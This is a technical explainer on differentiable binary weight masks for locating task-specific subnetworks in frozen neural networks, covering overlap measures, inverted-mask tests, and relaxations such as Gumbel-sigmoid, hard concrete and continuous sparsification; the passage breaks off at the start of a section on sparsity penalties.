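# Differentiable weight masks for finding task-specific subnetworks

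## What a weight mask shows about a trained network

Researchers use differentiable weight masks to find which parts of a trained neural network perform which functions. A mask contains a zero or a one for each weight, or adjustable number, in the network. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry removes the weights paired with zeros and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers choose one function, such as addition in a network that both adds and multiplies, and search for a mask that keeps few weights while the network can still add. The remaining weights form a subnetwork for addition. A second search finds a subnetwork for multiplication, and comparing the two gives some evidence on whether the network uses separate weights for these functions or the same ones.

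### Weights, training and removal

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which holds one number at a time. To get its number, a unit multiplies every number coming from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Leaving that function aside, unit $j$ computes

$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i$$

where the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers and $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$. Training changes the weights. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples, and gradient descent works out for every weight which small change would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Freezing a network means stopping this process, so that the weights keep their final values whatever else anyone trains around them.

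Setting $w_{ji}$ to zero removes unit $i$'s contribution to the sum that unit $j$ computes. Unit $j$ still adds up its other inputs, and $i$ still feeds every other unit in the next layer. The surviving weights keep their values, but unit $j$ now computes a different function. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018), which presents a method for adding new tasks to a fixed network, gives the example of a unit with weights 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1. If all four inputs are 1, the total is 1.5. A mask of 0, 1, 1, 0 keeps only the weights 0.9 and −0.5, which reduces the total to 0.4.

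Setting masked-out weights to zero is a convention from work on making networks smaller. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which adapts a mask method to the study of language models, points out that interpretability researchers use zeros less often and tend to replace a unit's output with the output it would have had on a corrupted input. The difference matters partly because later layers have adapted to the values they normally receive, so a zero may disrupt them by being unusual as well as by carrying no information. A single weight has no obvious "corrupted" value, though, and the weight-mask studies still use zero.

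### The procedure

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) sets out the four-step method that most later work follows.

1. Train the network on the full task. In their simplest example the input is two two-digit numbers and a flag for the operation, and the output is the sum or the product modulo 100, so that 75 + 85 gives 60 and 43 × 25 gives 75.
2. Freeze the weights once the network is almost always right.
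3. Train a mask on a subtask. For addition, this means leaving out all multiplication examples and adjusting the mask alone, under a penalty for keeping weights. Then do the same for multiplication with a fresh mask.
4. Run the masked network on several tasks, including ones the mask never met in training.

In symbols, each weight $w_i$ becomes

$$w'_i = w_i \cdot b_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $b_i$ is the mask entry. Csordás and colleagues rule out values in between, because a mask that could shrink one weight to 0.3 of its size and another to 0.8 would have a way of building a new function out of the old weights. (Gradient descent cannot act directly on a zero-or-one choice, so during training a smooth stand-in takes its place.)

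In principle, the subtask can be anything the network can do, including something novel that it generalizes to. Csordás and colleagues always used a subset of the original training data, so the network had already learned the function the mask was supposed to pick out, and a failure to generalize could not explain a bad result. They also advise choosing subtasks for which removing the subnetwork, or removing everything else, should measurably change performance on some test set.

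### From pruning to inspection

Researchers first used masks to shrink networks. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) defines pruning as turning a model $f(x; W)$ into $f(x; M \odot W')$, where $M$ is a binary mask, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the weights $W'$ may differ from the original $W$ because pruning is often followed by retraining. Pruning can remove over 90% of the weights without loss of accuracy, and Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether one could have trained the small network alone from the start. They trained a network, removed the weights of smallest magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. Subnetworks 10–20% of the original size, or smaller, matched the original's accuracy in no more training steps. They hypothesized that a randomly initialized, dense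 network contains such a subnetwork. Instead of deriving the mask from the sizes of the weights, Mallya and colleagues trained it by gradient descent on top of a fixed network that had already learned to classify the ImageNet photographs. One mask per new task (birds, cars, flowers, paintings, sketches) brought the error within a percentage point of a network fine-tuned for that task alone, and each mask needed only one bit of storage per weight. Researchers began using masks to inspect trained networks in 2021, when Csordás and colleagues presented their work at the ICLR conference and Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched the language model BERT for subnetworks that tag parts of speech or parse sentences. Cao and colleagues wanted pruning "to reveal what the model already captures, rather than learn new tasks". *Analyzing the Inner Workings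 of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses their technique.

*Piggyback*, an ancestor of mask-based inspection, used a mask and a new output layer to turn a classifier of photographs into a classifier of sketches. A mask under which a network adds correctly might likewise have created an adder that the network never used. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that masks can get useful performance even from random, untrained weights. A working mask therefore shows that the kept weights are enough for the subtask, but testing whether the trained network relied on them in that way requires separate controls.

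### Why weights and not units

Earlier searches for modules in neural networks grouped units, for instance by how strongly they connect to each other or how similarly they respond. Csordás and colleagues object that the weights do the computing, while a unit can simply pass a signal along. Two functions can send their results through the same unit without sharing any weights.

Their example is the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a state from each step to the next. An LSTM contains gates, units with values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the state to keep, overwrite or pass on. A gate takes the form

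$$g = \sigma(Wx + Uh)$$

with $x$ the current input, $h$ the state carried over, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose one function opens the gate on the basis of the input, through the weights in $W$, and another opens it on the basis of the state, through $U$. An analysis of units would find the same gate busy in both cases and count it as shared. An analysis of weights would find two separate mechanisms that happen to end at the same place.

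In BERT, Cao and colleagues can attach one mask entry to a whole weight matrix, to all the weights of one neuron, or to a single weight. They chose neurons for most of their experiments. They mask 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, so the number of entries ranges from 72 to about 42 million. More entries give the search more freedom to build something that was not in the trained network. A mask over single weights gives the finest view, so it is the right tool for testing whether two functions share the parts that compute them, but its results also need the most checking.

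### Specialization, reuse and composition

Csordás and colleagues look for two properties, both of which they treat as matters of degree. A network shows *specialization* if it uses different weights for very different functions. To compute $(a + b) \cdot c$, for example, it would add with one set of weights and multiply with another. A network shows *reuse* if it uses the same weights for the same function wherever the function is needed. A network that computes both $a \cdot b$ and $(c + d) \cdot e$ would then have one multiplier, which takes its first operand from the input for the first expression and from the adder for the second.

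An engineer might want separate weights for different functions so that later training on one does not overwrite another, and a single multiplier so that every expression containing a product helps to train it. Because $c + d$ covers a wider range than $a$ does, the single multiplier also trains on numbers that $a \cdot b$ alone would never supply.

Csordás and colleagues distinguish reuse from composition, which means feeding the result of one function into another, in a footnote. Neither implies the other. A network could compute $a \cdot b \cdot c$ with two separate multipliers, the second working on the output of the first, which would be composition without reuse. A standard Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, probably has to do it this way, because the second multiplication needs the result of the first and so must happen in a later layer, which has its own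 weights. A network might also use one multiplier for $a \cdot b$ and, on another occasion, for $c \cdot d$ without ever combining the results, which would be reuse without composition. Finding two copies of a function in a network is therefore evidence against reuse, but it does not show whether the network composes functions.

### Measuring overlap

The obvious way to compare two masks is to count the weights they have in common. Imagine a network with ten weights, a mask for subtask A and a mask for subtask B:

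| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask for B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both masks keep weights 5 and 6, and seven weights appear in at least one of them. *Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the number of shared weights by the number that appear in either mask, which gives 2/7, or about 0.29. *Intersection over minimum* (IoMin) divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 2/3, or about 0.67. If mask B kept weights 4, 5 and 6 instead, all its weights would also be in A, so IoU would rise to 3/6 and IoMin to 1. Both measures are 0 when the masks share no weights and 1 when they are identical.

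Reporting both IoU and IoMin helps because subtasks differ in size. In the arithmetic network of Csordás and colleagues, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU of the two masks could not have exceeded about 0.26 even if every addition weight had also served multiplication. IoMin can reach 1 whatever the sizes of the masks, but it has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Three weights chosen at random from ten would include 1.8 of A's six on average, so the overlap of two in the table is about what chance would give. In general, the expected IoMin of two unrelated masks equals the density of the larger one (the share of all weights it keeps).

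A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how many weights two functions ought to share. Addition and multiplication both read and write digits, so it would be sensible for them to share some weights for that. Csordás and colleagues therefore try not to base conclusions on the amount of overlap alone, and also look at which abilities the network loses when they remove weights.

### Testing a mask and its inverse

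If the network still answers correctly on task A with A's mask applied, the kept weights are sufficient for A. Running the same masked network on task B tests whether the subnetwork is specific to A, in which case it should fail on B. However, that failure is weak evidence about which weights B uses, because B may use all the kept weights and need others too.

The *inverted mask* has the zeros and ones exchanged. It removes the subnetwork for A and keeps everything else, including weights that neither subtask uses. If the network now fails on A, it needed something in the removed set. If it still succeeds on B, then B can do without the whole set. The combinations that matter most are these:

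| How the network is arranged | Mask for A, tested on A | Mask for A, tested on B | Inverted mask, tested on A | Inverted mask, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint subnetworks for A and B | works | fails | fails | works |
| A and B share weights that both need | works | fails, unless B lies inside A | fails | fails |
| A second copy of A outside the mask, B separate | works | fails | works | works |

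The pattern is clearest when the subnetworks are disjoint. Csordás and colleagues found two masks with hardly any weights in common, and removing either subnetwork left the other's subtask nearly intact. In the slides for their 2021 talk, they introduce this removal test, called inversion, as a "confirmation" of what they had already concluded from the overlap.

The test is much less informative when subtasks share weights, and Csordás and colleagues say that inversion is limited to entirely disjoint weights. In the ten-weight example, the inverted mask for A removes two of B's three weights, so B will probably fail, but it might fail just as badly after losing one. The size of the drop in performance is therefore a poor guide to how much the subtasks share or what the shared weights do. In the arithmetic network, addition and multiplication use the same input and output units, so an inverted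 mask that cuts the connections to the output can break both operations, even if the middle layers compute them separately.

Redundant copies of a subnetwork cause the opposite problem. Training rewards masks that keep few weights, so the mask tends to pick one copy and drop the other, and the inverted mask then keeps the dropped copy. The network still performs A, although it may have been using both copies before it was masked. Csordás and colleagues saw something like this in a network they trained to do two additions on separate inputs. When they inverted a mask in the middle layers and left the first and last layers unmasked, the network still got around 90% on the addition whose subnetwork they had removed. They suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks that can each do the addition, but they leave the cause open. An inverse that still performs A therefore doesn't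 prove that the mask picked irrelevant weights. A failing inverse doesn't prove that every weight in the mask matters either, because removing one critical weight is enough to cause the failure.

More recent work uses the inverted mask in training rather than as a test afterwards. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) trains masks on speech models with a loss that contains a "completeness" term, which pushes the network under the inverted mask towards random guessing on the subtask. This addresses redundancy directly, since leaving a working second copy outside the mask now increases the loss. But the inverted network's failure is then much weaker as independent evidence, because the mask was trained to cause it. Training could also easily satisfy this term by including in the mask some weights that every task needs.

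A further requirement rules out that shortcut. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) train masks over the neurons and attention heads of language models to find the components behind one fact in one question format. Their loss has separate terms for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Necessity means that removing the components ruins the answer. To test sufficiency, they blank out the subject of the question, copy in the components' activity from a normal run, and check whether the answer comes back, rather than running the components alone. Specificity, which corresponds to the last column of the table, means that removing the components must leave the same fact intact in other question formats, and other facts intact in the same format. They then test all three on question wordings they had not used to train the mask.

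## How a binary mask is trained by gradient descent

A network with only 300 weights has about $10^{90}$ possible masks, too many to try one by one. Gradient descent avoids this search, but it needs quantities it can change by small amounts. Mask-training methods therefore give each weight a trainable real number $l_i$, called the mask logit, and a rule that turns the logit into a mask entry. A higher logit makes the weight more likely to be kept. The simplest rule would be a step function, which gives 1 if $l_i > 0$ and 0 otherwise, but gradient descent can't train the logits through it. Raising a logit from 2.000 to 2.001 changes neither the mask nor the loss, so the slope of the loss is zero there, and at the jump from 0 to 1 the slope does not exist.

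Letting mask entries take any value between 0 and 1 would give gradient descent a slope to follow, but it would also allow the rescaling that Csordás and colleagues rule out. For example, suppose a unit computes $10a + 10b$ from two digits $a$ and $b$. Mask entries of 1 and 0.1 would change this to $10a + b$, the two-digit number formed by $a$ and $b$, which the original unit did not compute. A binary mask could only leave the sum unchanged or reduce it to $10a$, $10b$ or 0. The usual compromise is a *relaxation*, a smooth approximation of the zero-or-one choice that provides a slope during training and is replaced by a binary mask by the end.

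### The Gumbel-sigmoid

Csordás and colleagues randomly sample each mask entry as 0 or 1, where 1 keeps the corresponding weight and 0 removes it. Each entry has a logit, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts into the probability of keeping the weight. They start every weight at a keep probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a logit of $\log 9 \approx 2.197$, so the first masks remove about a tenth of the weights at random.

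A coin flip has no slope either. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) presents a way around this for choices among any number of categories, and Csordás and colleagues derive the version for two. The trick is to draw the randomness separately from the logit. Draw two numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l - \log\left(\log U_1 / \log U_2\right)}{\tau}\right)$$

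where $\tau$ is a positive constant called the temperature, which Csordás and colleagues set to 1. (The name comes from the Gumbel distribution, which $-\log(-\log U)$ follows. The noise in the formula is the difference between two such variables.) Since $U_1$ and $U_2$ do not depend on $l$, each draw makes $s$ a smooth function of the logit.

The sample $s$ is still a fraction, so the next step rounds it at 0.5, and rounding is a step function again. The *straight-through estimator* deals with this by using one value in the forward pass, when the network computes its output, and another in the backward pass, when gradient descent works out the slopes:

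$$b = \left[\mathbb{1}_{s > 0.5} - s\right]_{\text{stop}} + s$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{s>0.5}$ is 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means that the backward pass treats the bracket as a constant. In the forward pass the two copies of $s$ cancel, so $b$ is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass the bracket contributes nothing and the slope of $s$ remains. With $w' = w \cdot b$ for the masked weight and $L$ for the loss, the gradient that reaches the logit is

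$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w'} \cdot w \cdot \frac{s(1-s)}{\tau}$$

The rounded sample keeps the weight with probability exactly $\sigma(l)$. Rounding gives 1 when $l > \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)$. Both logarithms inside the fraction are negative, so this rearranges to $U_1 > U_2^{\,e^l}$. For a given $U_2$, that happens with probability $1 - U_2^{\,e^l}$, and averaging over $U_2$ gives

$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - U_2^{\,e^l}\right) dU_2 = 1 - \frac{1}{e^l + 1} = \sigma(l)$$

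So $b$ is a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip, with mean $\sigma(l)$.

Two draws for a weight at the starting logit of 2.197 illustrate the process. If $U_1 = U_2 = 0.5$, the ratio of the logarithms is 1 and the noise is zero, so $s = \sigma(2.197) = 0.90$ and the weight is kept. The logit's gradient is $0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.09$ times $w \cdot \partial L/\partial w'$. If $U_1 = 0.01$ and $U_2 = 0.9$, the ratio is 43.7 and its logarithm is 3.78, so the sigmoid's argument falls to −1.58, $s$ is about 0.17, and the weight is removed. The logit still receives a gradient, about $0.17 \times 0.83 = 0.14$ times $w \cdot \partial L/\partial w'$, because $\partial L/\partial w'$ measures how the loss would change if a little of the weight were restored. If restoring it would lower the loss, the logit rises and the weight is more likely to be kept in later samples.

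A single random mask gives noisy information about any one weight because it also randomly keeps or removes all the others. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw several masks per training step. They normally divide a batch of 128 examples into four parts, each with its own mask, but use eight masks in an experiment that trains the weights and masks together.

After training, a fixed mask replaces the random ones. It keeps every weight whose keep probability exceeds 0.5, or equivalently whose logit is positive. This is usually safe because most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, but it can fail badly when weights are interchangeable. Suppose the network needs only one of ten weights, and each is kept independently with probability 0.3. A random mask contains at least one of them 97% of the time, so the network works during training, but the threshold removes all ten. Csordás and colleagues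 had a similar problem on SCAN, a dataset of written commands and the action sequences they stand for. With large word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), there were many redundant ways to carry the input forward, each with a low probability, and the threshold removed the whole input-to-hidden layer. Shrinking the embeddings to 16 numbers per word solved the problem.

### Does the temperature matter?

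Csordás and colleagues claim that the temperature $\tau$ can take any value. They argue that the rounded sample does not depend on it, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$ is the same, and that $\tau$ only scales the logit's gradient by $1/\tau$. They trained their masks with the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so a constant factor would mostly cancel.

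The temperature $\tau$ doesn't affect the forward pass, because dividing by a positive number never changes which side of 0.5 a sample falls on, and $\tau$ drops out of the derivation above. It does affect the backward factor, $s(1-s)/\tau$, both directly and through $s$. When $\tau$ drops from 1 to 0.1 in the two worked draws, the factor falls from 0.09 to about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ in one and from 0.14 to about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ in the other, because both samples now lie extremely close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. Scaling with $1/\tau$ alone would have made both factors ten times larger. For a logit of 2.197 at this temperature, about 91% of draws have a factor below 0.07, while the rest go up to 2.5. The average factor hardly changes (0.105 at a temperature of 1, and close to 0.09 at very low temperatures), but a few draws now supply nearly all of it. The factor behaves like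 a constant divided by $\tau$ only at high temperatures, where every $s$ is near 0.5.

Adam cannot undo this, because it rescales the steps without making the gradients less erratic. In Csordás and colleagues' setup, the sparsity penalty pushes every logit down by the same amount at any temperature, so changing the task gradient also changes the balance between the two. Adam doesn't correct that balance, because it rescales the sum of the two gradients. Changing the temperature would therefore probably require tuning the penalty again. Csordás and colleagues used a temperature of 1 throughout and tuned the penalty at that setting, so this doesn't undermine their results.

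### The bias of the straight-through estimator

The temperature also affects the bias of the gradient estimate. Ideally, the gradient for a logit would depend on the difference between the loss with the weight and the loss without it. The straight-through estimator uses only the slope of the loss at the sampled mask value, either 0 or 1.

Suppose that scaling a weight by $b$ gives a loss of $k(1-b)^2$. The loss is flat at $b=1$, when the weight is kept, and rises to $k$ at $b=0$, when it is removed. A weight in a fully trained network might behave roughly like this. At a logit of 2.197, raising the logit slightly lowers the expected loss at a rate of $0.09k$. Draws that keep the weight contribute nothing to the straight-through gradient, because the loss is flat there. At a temperature of 1, the draws that remove it bring the average to about $0.04k$, less than half the correct value. As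 the temperature approaches zero, the average approaches the correct value of $0.09k$, but this depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is $k(1-b)^4$ instead, the average approaches $0.18k$, twice the correct value.

More general work on these estimators is consistent with this. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a study of gradient estimators for discrete variables, reports that a smaller temperature gives low bias but high variance in practice. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) compares the straight-through version with one that uses the soft sample in both passes. The soft version becomes unbiased as the temperature goes to zero, but its variance grows rapidly. The straight-through version avoids this steep trade-off but keeps some bias even in the limit. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020)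 lists low variance as an advantage of the straight-through family. It lists as a disadvantage that these estimators are not known to be unbiased for *any* gradient, so they may not follow the slope of even a slightly different loss.

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, raise this objection for masks. They search for sparse subnetworks early in training, with the weights frozen during the search. They argue that straight-through gradients don't correspond to the true objective and leave many weights stagnating, so the search may never consider some of them. Their method skips the rounding and multiplies the weights by the fractional sample $s$, at a temperature of 2/3. They describe the resulting gradients as "unbiased" in one passage and "only slightly biased" in another. The second description is accurate,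 because the gradients are correct for a network with fractional masks, but they ultimately want a binary mask.

Their evidence against the straight-through estimator is mixed. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with 1.44% of the weights left, their method reaches 80.26% accuracy. They list 10.00%, which is chance level for ten classes, for a straight-through method called edge-popup, but 77.89% for Gem-Miner, another straight-through method. The figures for both rivals come from an earlier paper. Edge-popup forces a fixed density on each layer and Gem-Miner does not, so edge-popup's collapse may have more to do with that restriction than with the estimator. The stagnation argument also seems weaker for the Gumbel-sigmoid, where noise keeps moving weights whose mask values are still unsettled in and out of the network, and a removed weight still gets a gradient.

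Csordás and colleagues had already answered part of the objection in 2021. With a weight mask, the only rounding step is between each logit and its weight. The gradient travels back through the ordinary layers to a masked weight, then passes through the straight-through estimator to the logit, so each gradient path includes at most one rounding step. In a network with binary units, the gradient passes through a rounding step in every layer, and the errors can compound.

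This is a good reply to the worry about accumulation, but a single crossing can still be off by a factor of two, as the example shows. Agreement between masks trained from different random seeds can't rule out this error, since every run would share the same bias. The bias is less of a problem for showing that a subnetwork is sufficient, because the final test runs the network with a fixed binary mask and measures accuracy directly, without any estimated gradient. It is most of a problem for claims about which weights are unnecessary and how many weights two subtasks share, because a biased search can keep weights it should have dropped.

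### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, wanted to shrink networks during training and disliked both of the existing options. The straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. The soft sample $s$ alone (researchers also call its distribution the *concrete* distribution) never reaches zero, so it never actually removes anything. Their alternative stretches the soft sample a little beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips whatever sticks out. Written with a logit $l$ and temperature $\tau$ as before, and a single uniform number $u$:

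$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + l}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = 1.2\,s - 0.1, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

The noise has the same distribution as in the Gumbel-sigmoid, but the formula uses one uniform random number instead of two. The stretched value $\bar{s}$ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, and the clipped value $z$ multiplies the weight.

The gate is exactly 0 when $\bar{s} \le 0$, which means $s \le 1/12$. At a logit (or "location") of 0 this happens when

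$$u \le \frac{1}{1 + 11^{\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 2/3$, the right-hand side is $1/(1 + 4.95)$, or about 0.17. By symmetry, the gate is exactly 1 with the same probability, and in the remaining 66% of draws it lies between 0 and 1. Drawing $u = 0.1$ removes the weight, $u = 0.9$ leaves it unchanged, and $u = 0.3$ reduces it to 16% of its size. At a temperature of 0.5, which Louizos and colleagues use in their illustration, the probabilities of exactly 0 and exactly 1 are each about 0.23.

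This gives true zeros without rounding, so the gradient is exact for the network as it runs in training. The clipping and the fractional gate values both have drawbacks. Wherever the gate is clipped, its slope is zero and the logit gets no gradient from the task loss. This happens in a third of draws at a logit of 0, and in about two thirds at the logit of 2.197 from the earlier example. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients are sparse but don't expect this to cause trouble, because common activation functions also have flat regions. The noise also moves the gate in and out of its flat regions, so the gate's average value still changes smoothly with the logit.

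The fractions matter more for inspection, because during training the network can rely on a weight at 16% of its size, which is the kind of rescaling that Csordás and colleagues wanted to exclude. Fractions can also remain after training. At test time Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use $1.2\,\sigma(l) - 0.1$, clipped as before, which is a fraction for every logit between about −2.4 and 2.4. A researcher who wants a strictly binary mask has to round the remaining fractions and check that the network still works. Cao and colleagues used the hard concrete distribution for their masks on BERT, with one random mask per training step instead of the four to eight that Csordás and colleagues used.

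### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, removed the noise altogether. Their mask entry is a plain sigmoid with a steepness $\beta$:

$$m = \sigma(\beta\, l)$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is a gentle curve, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the step function that gradient descent could not handle at the start. The method begins with the easy problem and gradually turns it into the hard one. In training step $t$ out of $T$ the steepness is

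$$\beta_t = \beta_T^{\,t/T}$$

which rises exponentially from 1 to a final value $\beta_T$, usually 200. A logit of 0.05 gives a mask entry of 0.51 at the start, 0.67 halfway through (where $\beta$ is about 14) and 0.99995 at the end. A logit of −0.05 goes to nearly zero over the same period. At the end the actual step function replaces the sigmoid, which guarantees a binary mask and by then changes almost nothing.

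The slope of the mask entry with respect to its logit is $\beta\, m(1-m)$. For the logit of 0.05, the slope starts at 0.25, grows to about 3.1 halfway through training, and falls to 0.009 by the end. The mask therefore stops training by itself at high steepness, and a higher final steepness makes it stop earlier. Savarese and colleagues recommend a final steepness of around 150 or 200. They also found that the common starting value of the logits affects the density far more than the final steepness does. Weights that start with slightly negative logits will be removed unless training on the task raises those logits above zero.

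The mask is deterministic, so at any given point in training the same input always produces the same output. However, the network uses fractional masks for much of training, and a logit that worked under a gentle sigmoid can get stuck on the wrong side of zero once the sigmoid steepens and its gradient there vanishes.

### Scores and thresholds

Mallya and colleagues used neither noise nor a sigmoid in *Piggyback*. Each weight has a score, and the mask keeps the weight if its score is at least 0.005. The backward pass ignores the threshold and gives the score the gradient of the binary mask entry,

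$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ji}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j} \cdot w_{ji} \cdot x_i$$

with $x_i$ the input and $y_j$ the unit's total. This is the straight-through estimator in its barest form. All scores start at 0.01, so training begins with the complete network. Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 moves a score by roughly that amount per step, so a weight needs about 50 steps of consistent pressure to drop out. When they started instead from random scores that removed half the weights, the results were poor.

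Every method here multiplies weights by a mask, so the weight $w_{ji}$ appears in the mask's gradient, and layers with large weights get large mask gradients. Mallya and colleagues tried to compensate by adjusting the starting scores or the gradients for each layer. Accuracy was about two percentage points higher when they instead gave all scores the same starting value and let Adam do the scaling. They also tried masks with entries of −1, 0 and 1, which can flip a weight's sign, and found no significant difference.

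Noise-free masks remain in use. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) uses a binary mask in the forward pass and the slope of $\sigma(l)$ in the backward pass, which is the method of Csordás and colleagues without the random numbers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes masks over the internal nodes of language models, each computed by applying a step function to a parameter kept between −1 and 1. This method required an automated search over the training settings for every combination of model and task. Results were generally poor early in the search and improved dramatically towards the end, so a bad mask may be due to bad settings rather than the absence of a small subnetwork.

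### How the relaxations compare

| Method | Noise in training | Mask values in training | Gradient | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-sigmoid, straight-through | yes | 0 or 1 | biased by the rounding | one fixed mask replaces random ones |
| Hard concrete | yes | 0, 1 or a fraction | exact for the soft mask, zero where clipped | noise disappears, some fractions may remain |
| Continuous sparsification | no | fractions that approach 0 or 1 | exact for the soft mask, fades late in training | almost none |
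| Score and threshold | no | 0 or 1 | biased by the threshold | none |

All four methods add one trainable number per weight, and Adam stores two running averages for each of these, so training a mask takes about as much memory for parameters and optimizer state as training the network did. Savarese and colleagues found that adding the mask parameters increased training time by about 10%. The random methods may also need to sample several masks per step to reduce the noise.

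Savarese and colleagues compared how many weights each method could remove from ResNet-20 while staying within two percentage points of the full network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Continuous sparsification removed 94.4%, the hard concrete method removed 13.6%, and deleting the smallest weights removed 80.0%. Part of the trouble with hard concrete was the switch from random to fixed gates. With the standard fixed gates, accuracy fell to the level of guessing once more than 90% of the weights were gone. Savarese and colleagues got much better results at high sparsity by drawing several random masks and keeping the best one, and the 13.6% already includes that improvement.

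This comparison doesn't rank the methods for inspection, because Savarese and colleagues were testing their own method, and they trained the weights together with the mask and fine-tuned them afterwards. Training weights under a constantly changing mask is harder than keeping them frozen. Arora and Teuscher froze the weights during the search and used random fractional masks on the same network. Their method came within a percentage point of the accuracy of repeated pruning and retraining (80.26% against 80.90%, with 1.44% of the weights left) with about a tenth of the computation. So a noisy search can still work well, at least when the weights are frozen. These percentages are not comparable with the ones from Savarese and colleagues, because Arora and Teuscher fixed the density and measured accuracy after training the surviving weights.

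The mismatch between training and testing matters most for claims about what a frozen network contains. It is easy to measure by comparing the network's accuracy under the final binary mask with its accuracy at the end of mask training. A large drop means that the final subnetwork differs from the one the search was optimizing. Bias is harder to detect, and the most practical check is probably to repeat the search with a different relaxation.

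### Masking weights, neurons or whole layers

Any of these relaxations can also be applied to groups of weights. The weights in a group share one mask entry, so they are kept or removed together, and the shared logit receives the sum of their gradients. Louizos and colleagues used one gate per neuron in fully connected layers and one per feature map in image networks, because removing whole neurons saves computation in practice, while scattered zeros often do not.

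Cao and colleagues varied how many of BERT's weights shared each mask entry. Even their coarsest mask, with one entry for each of 72 matrices, reached high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and parsing when combined with a newly trained output layer. However, a mask that coarse reveals very little about how computation is divided within each matrix.

Coarse masks can overstate how many weights two tasks share. If a neuron has four incoming weights, two used for addition and two for multiplication, a mask over single weights can give each operation its own pair, with no overlap. A mask over neurons has to keep all four weights for both operations, so the overlap appears complete. The LSTM gate is an example because it has separate weights for input and state.

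Some recent methods combine several levels. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains masks for large blocks and for the neurons inside them at the same time, and switching off a block switches off all its neurons. Wei and colleagues use Gumbel-sigmoid masks over both the weights of a speech model and the connections between its components. This means a weight can be kept even if the connection that would carry its result onwards is removed.

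Researchers also leave some parameters unmasked. Csordás and colleagues did not mask the word embeddings in their SCAN experiments, and Mallya and colleagues did not mask the biases (constants added to each unit's weighted sum of inputs). A density figure for such a network covers only the weights that the mask could have removed.

Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023) present *NeuroSurgeon*, a software toolkit that makes it easier to try these options on the same model. It works with widely used models from the Hugging Face library, including BERT, GPT-2 and the image classifier ResNet, and trains hard concrete or continuous sparsification masks over weights or neurons. It can also delete the smallest weights, as a baseline that a trained mask should beat. As a demonstration, they trained a two-layer GPT-2-style network on addition and multiplication and found a subnetwork for each. The two subnetworks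 overlapped almost entirely in the first layer's feedforward block, which processes each position in the text separately, but had very little in common in the second layer's feedforward block and in two of that layer's attention heads, which move information between positions.

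## The sparsity penalty and its effect on measured overlap

To find the weights a task uses, mask training needs a sparsity penalty, a second term in the loss that penalizes keeping weights. Suppose a researcher trains a mask on addition alone without this penalty. A weight that only multiplication uses has no effect on the addition loss, so its logit gets no consistent gradient and stays near its starting value. Csordás and colleagues start every logit at 2.197, well above the threshold of zero, so the final mask would keep this weight and nearly every other, dropping only those that interfere with addition. A mask for multiplication would look much the same, and the two masks would overlap almost completely even if the network used entirely separate weights for the two operations.

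### Three penalties

Csordás and colleagues use the plain sum of the logits:

$$R = \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

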